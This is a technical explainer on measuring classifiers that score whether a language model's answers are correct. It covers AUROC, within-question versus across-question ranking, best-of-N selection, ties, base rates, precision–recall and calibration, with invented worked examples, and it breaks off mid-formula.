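# Evaluating classifiers that predict whether a model's output is correct: AUROC, selection gains and held-out generalisation

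## What a critic is and what its scores are used for

A critic is a classifier that scores a language model's output by how likely it is to be correct. The model that produced the output is called the generator. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people have time to check only a small share of the answers, so developers use critics to decide which answers to pass on to a user and which of several attempts to keep. Researchers usually summarise a critic's quality with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The two answers may come from different questions or from the same question, and a critic can rank well in one case and no better than chance in the other.

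### Questions, answers and labels

A question is a single problem or prompt, such as an arithmetic word problem or a software bug report. A task is a group of questions that require the same kind of skill, and researchers usually represent it with one or more datasets. Generators normally sample their text with some randomness, so ten runs on one question can give ten different answers, with perhaps three of them correct.

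Every answer in an evaluation has a correctness label, a 1 or a 0, that is treated as the truth. The label may come from an answer key, from unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), from a person or from another model. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), generators wrote free-form replies to exam questions, and a grading model marked them against the true answers. A critic uses only the question and the generator's answer, which it must do to be useful on questions that don't yet have a known answer.

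Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, write the label of a response r to a question q as y(q, r), which is 0 or 1, and a critic as a function v(q, r) that returns a number. The number need not be a probability. To rank responses, it only has to be higher where y is 1 than where y is 0. A few domains have a perfect checker. For example, Lean, a formal language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Most questions have no perfect checker, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the available substitutes as weak verifiers, with noisy scores and many false positives.

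The base rate, π, is the share of the generator's answers that are correct. It depends on both the generator and the task. Gemma3-27B, one of the generators that Xiao and colleagues studied, answered 78.8% of the questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU correctly. A critic that approved all of those answers would be right 78.8% of the time without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, which is one reason to use measures based on ranking.

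### Kinds of critic

Xiao and colleagues define a "correctness model" as any system that can give a confidence that a response to a query is correct. This broad definition is useful because such systems differ greatly in how much compute they need and what input they take.

The critic that takes the least compute is the generator's own token-probability confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If p_t is the probability of the most likely token at position t, the score is the average of log p_t over all positions in the response. It is higher when the most likely token had a high probability at most steps. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with three similar ones on mathematical and scientific questions. None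 of the four needs training or another model call, but their scores also reflect a good deal besides correctness. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words in all five models, and the later pieces of a split word had higher certainty than its first piece, so the mix of tokens in a response can change its score.

One can also ask a model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and one of its own answers, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". Their score, called P(True), was the probability the model gave to the first option. With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 0.5 for typical answers and poorly calibrated, but a few examples improved them. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of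 them also helped, although less on tasks with long answers. A different model from the one that wrote the answer can also judge it. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two large models to predict each other's correctness as well as their own, and the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B predicted its own.

A linear probe uses the model's hidden states, the long vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer and token, instead of its text. The probe is usually a logistic regression, as in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). It multiplies each entry of one hidden state by a weight learned from labelled answers, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut long reasoning traces into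 chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, labelled each answer with the help of another model, and trained a small neural network on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk. When they searched over network sizes, many of the best probes were linear.

A probe's score can depend only on the text up to the position where it reads the hidden state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the generator has written any code. The probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass its unit tests with an AUROC of 0.881 on problems outside its training set, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. This is a strong result for forecasting success, but the score depends only on the prompt, so a hundred attempts at the same problem would all receive the same score. The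 same is true of P(IK), short for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly.

A fine-tuned verifier is a whole language model trained further to output a correctness score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the standard method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a generator briefly on the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict those labels. A solution with faulty reasoning therefore counted as correct if its final answer was right. For a new problem they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase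 in model size. Most verifiers score each answer separately. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built one that takes the hidden states of all the sampled answers together, on the grounds that agreement among them is evidence of correctness.

A prompted judge is a language model, often a different and stronger one than the generator, that receives instructions and a grading scale but no special training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examines a common version in which the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Prompted judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But preference is a looser standard than correctness, and judges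 tend to give coarse scores. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. They instead weight each grade on the scale by the probability the judge assigns to it and add up the results, which gives a finer score than the single most likely grade.

These kinds overlap. For example, fine-tuning a model on the true-or-false prompt turns P(True) into a trained verifier, which is how Xiao and colleagues built theirs.

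### Accepting an answer and choosing among answers

Whatever its source, a score has to lead to a decision, and two decisions dominate.

In the simpler use, the generator gives one answer to each question, and the system accepts the answer if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise it withholds the answer or sends the case to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction or the reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to modern image recognition in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. By rejecting about 40% of the images in a standard test, they could guarantee a 2% error rate on the rest with a probability of 99.9%. An error meant that the true category was not among the network's five best guesses. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models, and calls the share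 of answers accepted the coverage and the error rate among them the selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the critic ranks answers well. Kadavath and colleagues observed this effect with P(True), as answers that scored above 0.5 were right considerably more often than answers in general. Because each question has only one answer, the reduction in risk depends on how well the critic ranks answers to different questions.

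The other decision is which of several answers to the same question to return. In best-of-N, the generator samples N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, as Cobbe and colleagues did with N = 100. This requires no threshold, and the general level of the scores doesn't matter. If a critic's score is the sum of g(q), which depends only on the question, and h(q, r), which depends on the particular answer, then g(q) is the same for every answer to a question and best-of-N depends only on h. The accept-or-reject decision uses both parts, and it can work quite well on g alone, because a question's difficulty is a good predictor of whether an answer to it is wrong.

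Some systems choose by weighted vote, adding up the scores of all responses that reach the same final answer and returning the answer with the largest total. The outcome then depends on how often the generator produces each answer as well as on the critic. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one correct response scores 2 and four responses with the same wrong answer score 1 each. The wrong answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the critic ranked the correct response above all the wrong ones.

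Early stopping means making repeated attempts at a question and accepting the first one that scores above a threshold. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one critic for a coding agent both to choose among attempts and to stop early, on software problems where some of eight attempts succeeded and some failed. Picking the highest-scoring attempt solved 73.8% of the problems, against 57.9% for a random attempt. Early stopping with a threshold of 0.5 gained 17.7 percentage points over a random attempt and needed only 1.35 attempts on average. For this, the critic has to separate correct from incorrect attempts at one problem and also keep its scores on a common scale, so that 0.5 means roughly the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one.

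Critics also serve as rewards in the training of generators.

### Two critics on twelve answers

The invented data below cover three questions with four answers each. Question 1 is easy for the generator, with three correct answers, and question 3 is hard, with only one. Six of the twelve answers are correct, so the base rate is 0.5.

| Question | Answer | Correctness label | Critic A | Critic B |
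|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 1 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1b | 0 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1c | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1d | 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2a | 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2b | 0 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2c | 0 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2d | 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3a | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3b | 0 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3c | 1 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3d | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

When the scores are used to accept or reject answers at a threshold of 0.7, critic A accepts the four answers to question 1. Three of them are correct, which is clearly better than the base rate. Critic B accepts the four answers to question 3, and one of them is correct. At a threshold of 0.4, each critic accepts eight answers. Five of critic A's are correct, compared with four of critic B's, which is the number expected from accepting eight answers at random.

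Best-of-4 reverses the result. Critic B gives its highest score to a correct answer on every question (1a, 2a and 3c), so it gets all three right. Critic A selects 1a, 2b and 3b, and only 1a is correct. Picking at random would average one and a half correct answers out of three. Critic A's ranking of all the answers within each question is also no better than chance, since it scores the correct answer higher in exactly five of the ten possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Its scores follow the difficulty of the question, with averages of 0.90, 0.53 and 0.12, and the small differences around those averages are noise. Critic B ranks the answers correctly within each question, but its overall score level for a question has little to do with how often the generator answers that question correctly.

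Few real critics match critic A or critic B exactly, but many resemble critic A. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a judge whose scores correlated moderately with the reference labels overall. Using those scores to choose among four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Zhou and colleagues found that token-probability confidence was also better at telling questions apart than at telling apart answers to the same question, for every model and measure they tried. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a partial match to critic B. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

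## How AUROC is computed and what it says

AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Computing it requires only a list of scores and a correctness label for each.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose a critic scored five answers. The three correct ones got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two incorrect ones got 0.7 and 0.3. We start with a threshold above all the scores, so no answer passes, and then lower it past one score at a time. At each threshold, we compute the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that score at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate, which is the same share for incorrect answers.

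| Threshold | Answer that now passes | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | correct | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | incorrect | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | correct | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | correct | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | incorrect | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these six points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each time the threshold passes a correct answer, the curve rises by 1/3, and each time it passes an incorrect one, the curve moves right by 1/2. The curve's height is 1/3 over the left half and 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3, or 0.67.

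Counting pairs gives the same number. Three correct and two incorrect answers make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than both incorrect ones, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than only the one at 0.3. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The two results agree because each incorrect answer contributes one column to the area. With n₀ incorrect answers, each column is 1/n₀ wide. Its height is the true positive rate when the threshold reaches that answer, which is the share of correct answers that score higher. The columns therefore sum to the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the total number of pairs, n₁ × n₀, where n₁ is the number of correct answers. When scores are continuous, the sum becomes an integral of the true positive rate over the scores of incorrect answers.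 Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, interprets this integral both as the pair probability and as the average true positive rate with all false positive rates from 0 to 1 weighted equally.

The pair count is the same as a much older statistic, the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon U, which has a quicker formula for long lists. All the answers are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, and U is the sum of the correct answers' ranks minus n₁(n₁ + 1)/2, where n₁ is the number of correct answers. In the example, the correct answers have ranks 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10. Subtracting 6 gives the four correctly ordered pairs.

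### Ties

Two answers with the same score have no order, and the usual rule counts such a pair as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) points out that this equals the probability of a correct order when one breaks ties at random. The threshold passes all the tied answers at once, so the curve moves diagonally up and to the right. If the correct answer at 0.6 had scored 0.7 instead, it would tie with the incorrect answer, raising the count from 4 to 4.5 and AUROC to 0.75. A program that broke the tie by the order of the answers in a file would report 0.67 or 0.83.

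### What 1, 0.5 and lower values mean

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, so some threshold separates them perfectly. The AUROC doesn't show where that threshold is.

A critic that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that gives every answer the same score has exactly 0.5. Informative scores can also have an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC only measures whether correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. For example, if the correct answers score 0.9 and 0.1 and the incorrect ones 0.5 and 0.6, two of the four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.5, even though an extreme score always identifies a correct answer.

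An AUROC below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so a value well below 0.5 is evidence of a usable signal with the wrong sign. With few answers, though, chance alone can push the value to either side of 0.5. The evaluator also has to choose the direction on data other than the test answers, because picking the better direction on the test answers guarantees a reported AUROC of at least 0.5, even for a critic that scores at random.

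Some fields, such as credit scoring, instead report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1. It is 0 for a random critic and 1 for a perfect one. For the five answers above, it is 0.33.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Squaring the five scores gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16 for the correct answers and 0.49 and 0.09 for the incorrect ones. The order is the same, so AUROC is still 0.67. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their rank order (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021, *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*).

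This makes it possible to compare critics whose scores are on different scales. An average log probability is a negative number, a probe gives a value between 0 and 1, and a judge may grade from 1 to 10, but each ranks the same answers. The drawback is that AUROC doesn't show whether scores are badly scaled. Dividing every score by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, but a system that accepts answers scored above 0.5 would then reject them all. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, such as whether answers scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

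Changing the scores is guaranteed to leave AUROC the same only if the change is strictly increasing and the same for every answer. Rounding can alter AUROC by creating ties. Adding 0.2 to the scores of all the answers to one question can also alter it, because this can change their order relative to answers to other questions.

AUROC also stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that the scores within each class keep the same distribution, because the true positive rate depends only on correct answers and the false positive rate only on incorrect ones. Replacing each incorrect answer in the example with ten copies lowers the base rate from 3/5 to 3/23, but 40 of the 60 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.67. An evaluator can therefore collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers without biasing the result, even if the generator is usually right. But a user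 who keeps the same threshold will accept many more wrong answers after the copying, and AUROC does not reflect this change.

The condition about distributions is hard to meet. Suppose a new batch of questions adds two obviously bad incorrect answers, such as replies that break off halfway, and the critic gives both 0.1. All three correct answers outscore them, so 10 of the 12 pairs are now in the right order and AUROC rises to 0.83, although the critic separates the original five answers no better than before. Webb and Ting raised a general objection of this kind. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett, 2005) summarises it as the claim that people had overstated how well ROC graphs depict performance when class distributions change. The objection is serious for critics because a harder task usually brings different kinds of mistakes as well as more of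 them. AUROC can therefore differ between two tasks because the critic works less well on one of them or because the wrong answers there are harder to spot.

### Yes-or-no critics

Some critics output only "yes" or "no". They have a single threshold to choose, so the ROC curve has one point between its two corners, and AUROC follows from the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. In a random pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the critic gives "yes" to the correct one and "no" to the incorrect one with probability t(1 − f). It gives both the same verdict with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), and half of that counts. The sum simplifies to

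AUROC = ½(1 + t − f)

A critic that misjudges 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so its AUROC is 0.9. Correctly ordered pairs contribute 0.81 of this, and ties contribute 0.09.

The credit for ties matters a good deal here. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives an example in which a yes-or-no test correctly identified 50 of 85 positive cases and 52 of 84 negative ones. AUROC was 0.604 with half credit for ties and 0.364 with none. Most of the programs Muschelli tried in R, Python, SAS and Stata gave half credit, but one Stata command reported 0.364 and another 0.604 for the same data. Without tie credit, a coin toss scores 0.25, so someone who expects chance to be 0.5 would misread the result.

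Muschelli also objects to the straight lines that join the point to the corners, because they suggest a range of trade-offs that a yes-or-no test doesn't offer. A user can reach points on those lines, but only by accepting some answers at random. For example, accepting every "yes" and a random half of the "no" answers moves the critic above from true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1 to rates of 0.95 and 0.55. Few people would want to run a system that way. To compare a yes-or-no test with a graded one, Muschelli sensibly recommends choosing the best threshold for the graded test and comparing the error rates there.

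### Coarse scores and stated confidence

A critic with three or four possible scores has a milder form of the same problem. Let T be the share of correct–incorrect pairs that are tied, and A the share of the remaining pairs that are in the right order. Then

AUROC − ½ = (1 − T) × (A − ½)

If coarse scores tie some pairs without changing how well the critic orders the rest, AUROC moves towards 0.5 in proportion to the share of pairs tied. When 27% of correct–incorrect pairs are tied, as in the comparisons by Kwok and colleagues' judge, AUROC can be at most 0.865, which requires every other pair to be in the right order. Coarse scores can occasionally raise AUROC, when most of the pairs they tie were previously in the wrong order.

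Language models that state their confidence in words can give nearly all their answers a high score. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to state a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, but their accuracy was only 59–76%. AUROC was still above chance for every model, from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli attributes this to the minority of answers rated below 95, which made up 3–13% of the total in most of the models.

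An invented example shows how a few answers can have this effect. Of 100 answers, 70 are correct. The critic gives the top score to 68 of the correct answers and 24 of the incorrect ones, and a lower score to the other eight. The yes-or-no formula, with t = 68/70 and f = 24/30, gives an AUROC of 0.59, although 92 answers have the same score. Rejecting the other eight raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, but the scores can't be used to raise it further because the 24 remaining errors have the same score as the 68 correct answers.

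Cacioli argues that no system could act on a signal like this, and classes all seven models' stated confidence as invalid. The validity test split the scores at 50. In every model, about 95% or more of the wrong answers fell on the high side, and two models never gave a confidence below 50. With a false positive rate that high, the yes-or-no formula gives an AUROC of at most about 0.53 for a threshold of 50. In the better models, most of the ranking information must therefore lie in differences among scores above 50. A system could use some of that information by setting a higher threshold, so "invalid" is too strong for the model that reached 0.683, though not for the one at 0.527.

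The result applies when the prompt simply asks for a number and the generator always chooses its most likely next token. Cacioli found signs that the models had more information than their stated confidence showed. For example, average confidence across the models followed question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50. Each model gave one answer per question, so every pair used to compute these AUROCs compares answers to different questions.

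### Does AUROC average over the wrong thresholds?

AUROC summarises the whole ROC curve, including thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose that critic C says "yes" to half of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, while critic D says "yes" to 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. Their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.80, but a hospital that can hardly tolerate a wrong answer would still prefer C. The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.2, with C ahead below that rate and D ahead above it. Such crossings are common in practice. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which one classifier was ahead at every threshold on only one dataset. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, add that ranking classifiers by AUROC may not match their performance when only a small range of thresholds matters.

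Partial AUROC, which McClish proposed in 1989, addresses this problem directly by measuring the area only over a chosen range of false positive rates. Dividing this area by the range's width gives the average true positive rate within the range. For false positive rates up to 0.1, this average is 0.525 for critic C and 0.15 for critic D, so their order reverses. A small change in the range can reverse the order again, so an evaluator should fix the range before seeing the curves. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, also object that such measures have no clear interpretation in terms of the costs of decisions.

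Hand considers crossing curves a minor problem next to one that concerns costs. Let c be the cost of accepting an incorrect answer and 1 − c the cost of rejecting a correct one. With a base rate of π, the average loss per answer is

c(1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c)π × (1 − true positive rate)

For each c, some threshold minimises this loss. With calibrated scores, that threshold is c itself. Evaluators often don't know c in advance, so they might average the smallest loss over the values of c they consider plausible. Hand proved that 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) is such an average, in which the weight on each c depends on how often the critic gives scores near the best threshold for that c. Suppose two calibrated critics score the same answers, half of which are correct. If one critic's scores all lie close to 0.5, its AUROC mainly reflects situations in which the two errors are about equally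 bad. If the other's lie near 0.1 and 0.9, its AUROC mainly reflects situations in which one error is nine times as bad as the other. But how bad each error is depends on what people do with the answers, so it should be the same for both critics. Hand compares using AUROC in this way to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, weights values of c the same way for every classifier, giving most weight to moderate values and little to extreme ones. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2013), Hand and Anagnostopoulos extended the criticism beyond costs by showing that AUROC is also equivalent to an average share of correct classifications over thresholds that differ between classifiers.

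Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. If instead every c is equally likely and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights on costs are the same for every critic. They also point out that the pair interpretation doesn't depend on costs, so Hand's argument doesn't undermine AUROC as a measure of ranking.

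This second point is correct, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept it. The first works mathematically, but it assumes that people set a threshold by picking an answer at random, which hardly anyone does. Under Flach and colleagues' assumptions, even a perfect critic has an expected loss of 0.25 when half the answers are correct, on a scale where guessing has a loss of 0.5. Their criticism of the H measure is fairer, because its weights are also a matter of convention, and a user with a different view of how serious each kind of error is would need different weights.

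The two sides disagree least about decisions with a quota. If reviewers can check only a certain share of cases, the threshold depends on how the other cases score, so it can reasonably differ between critics. Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree that AUROC is coherent here, but it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for choosing the top K cases when K is unknown. For separate decisions with uncertain costs, they prefer measures that also check the probabilities, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. On this view, AUROC is better suited to a critic that chooses which answers to send to a review team of unknown size than to one that accepts or rejects each answer separately.

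In 2021, Hand and Anagnostopoulos also questioned whether the pair interpretation is of any practical use, since cases seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. Best-of-N comes closer to this situation than most uses of a classifier, because the system compares several answers directly. But those answers all belong to one question, whereas a pooled AUROC is computed over the answers to many questions together, so most of its pairs contain answers to different questions.

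## What AUROC leaves out: thresholds, base rates and calibration

A system that accepts or rejects answers based on a score needs a threshold. To choose one, a user has to know how many answers will be accepted, what share of them will be correct, and whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct. AUROC gives none of this information, so evaluators use other measures.

### Precision and the base rate

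Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the base rate is π, and a threshold has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A yes-or-no critic with a true positive rate t of 0.8 and a false positive rate f of 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.8 at every base rate, but its effect on 100 answers varies greatly with the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Precision | Correct rejected | Incorrect rejected |
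|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 18 | 31% | 2 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 2 | 97% | 18 | 8 |

Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If the generator is right half the time, 80% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right only a tenth of the time, 31% are. If it is right 90% of the time, 97% of the accepted answers are correct, but the classifier rejects 26 of every 100 answers, and 18 of those 26 are correct.

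Suppose also that accepting an incorrect answer loses as much as accepting a correct one gains. At a base rate of 0.5, the critic gains 30 (40 − 10), while accepting everything or nothing gives 0. At 0.1 it loses 10, so accepting nothing would be better. At 0.9 it gains 70, but accepting everything would gain 80. A graded critic might do better at another threshold, but its AUROC doesn't show which one.

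The formula is simpler in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the odds before applying the critic multiplied by t/f, which is 4 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9. Reaching 80% precision at a base rate of 0.1 would require a t/f of 36, which means a false positive rate of about 0.022 if t stays at 0.8. When correct answers are rare, only the far left of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is very low, is of much use.

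A critic's precision on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers applies only to a generator that is right half the time. For any other generator, the evaluator has to recalculate precision using that generator's base rate.

### The precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate) as the threshold moves. Evaluators often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUPRC. The usual estimate of this area is the average precision, which is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each correct answer's score.

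The five answers in the ROC example include correct ones scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and incorrect ones scored 0.7 and 0.3. Precision is 1 at the first correct answer, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average precision is 0.81. If we replace each incorrect answer with ten copies, the precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/13, and their average falls to 0.47, while AUROC stays at 0.67.

A random critic has an AUPRC close to the base rate, not 0.5. The value of 0.47 would therefore be worse than chance for the original five answers, but it is well above chance for the enlarged set, where the base rate is 0.13. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any base rate, but that one can't compare average precision between datasets with different base rates.

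AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive. If a generator is right 95% of the time, an evaluator may prefer to treat its errors as the positive class and measure how precisely the critic finds them. Reversing both the labels and the scores changes AUPRC but not AUROC.

For a single set of answers, the ROC and precision–recall curves contain the same information. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), Davis and Goadrich proved in 2006 that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision–recall curve, except at a recall of zero. If one critic's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its precision–recall curve is too, so AUROC and AUPRC rank the critics in the same order. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the rankings can differ when the critics' curves cross. In that case, AUPRC is higher for the critic that does better at low false positive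 rates.

### The dispute over rare correct answers

Many researchers consider AUPRC the better measure when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers about a classifier's reliability on such data, because people misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains this arithmetically: the false positive rate divides the false positives by all the negatives. Suppose a generator gives 10 correct answers and 990 incorrect ones. A classifier with a false positive rate of only 2% would still accept about 20 incorrect answers, so its precision couldn't exceed about one third.

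McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They start from a pair of formulas. Take the score of each correct answer as a threshold, and find the false positive rate there. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share of all answers above the threshold)

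Few answers score above a high threshold, so the division gives more weight to incorrect answers near the top of the ranking. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, this weighting is the only difference between the two measures.

For example, six answers ranked from highest score to lowest might be correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect. AUROC is then 0.67 and average precision is 0.76. Swapping the second and third answers, or the fourth and fifth, puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC to 0.78. But the upper swap raises average precision to 0.87, and the lower swap only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general for swaps of neighbouring answers in the wrong order. They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors are serious, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false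 positives are serious and only the top candidates go on to an expensive step, as in drug screening, and AUROC when missed positives are serious or when nobody has yet settled how the classifier will be used.

They also object that AUPRC can hide poor ranking within a group that has a low base rate. In simulations with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, choosing changes to the classifier by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the first group, and one version of the procedure made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the effect grew as the difference in base rates increased. Easy questions have a higher base rate of correct answers than hard ones, so a developer who selects a critic by AUPRC could end up with one that has improved mainly on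 easy questions.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare positives. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. This is good evidence that the claim spread by habit, but the mathematical argument is a better reason to doubt it.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier ask what a reader learns from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues ask which single number should decide between models. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can make a model look better than it is, but consider this irrelevant to comparing models. That is fair for a comparison, but a user deciding whether to adopt a critic at all needs to know how many bad answers it will accept. If the critic accepts only the answers it is most confident are correct, accepting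 a wrong one is usually the more serious error, and McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AUPRC in this situation.

Even then, AUPRC averages over recall levels the user may never choose, so precision at the intended threshold is a more direct measure. *Resolving power* also warns that estimates of the precision–recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* treats any ranking of crossing ROC curves by a single area as subjective.

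### Calibration error and the Brier score

A critic is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores near 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. A user can then set the threshold directly from the relative harm of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, as in Hand's analysis.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a classifier's scores and how often the answers are correct. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by score, usually ten of equal width, and finds the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, if 60 answers score 0.9 and 45 of them are correct, that bin is off by 0.15. If another 40 answers score 0.3 and 12 of them are correct, that bin has no error, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

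A low ECE doesn't make a critic useful. A critic that gives every answer a score equal to the base rate has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. Errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out, so the ECE depends on where the bins begin and end.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, needs no bins. If a share p of the answers with score s are correct, their average squared difference is

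(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

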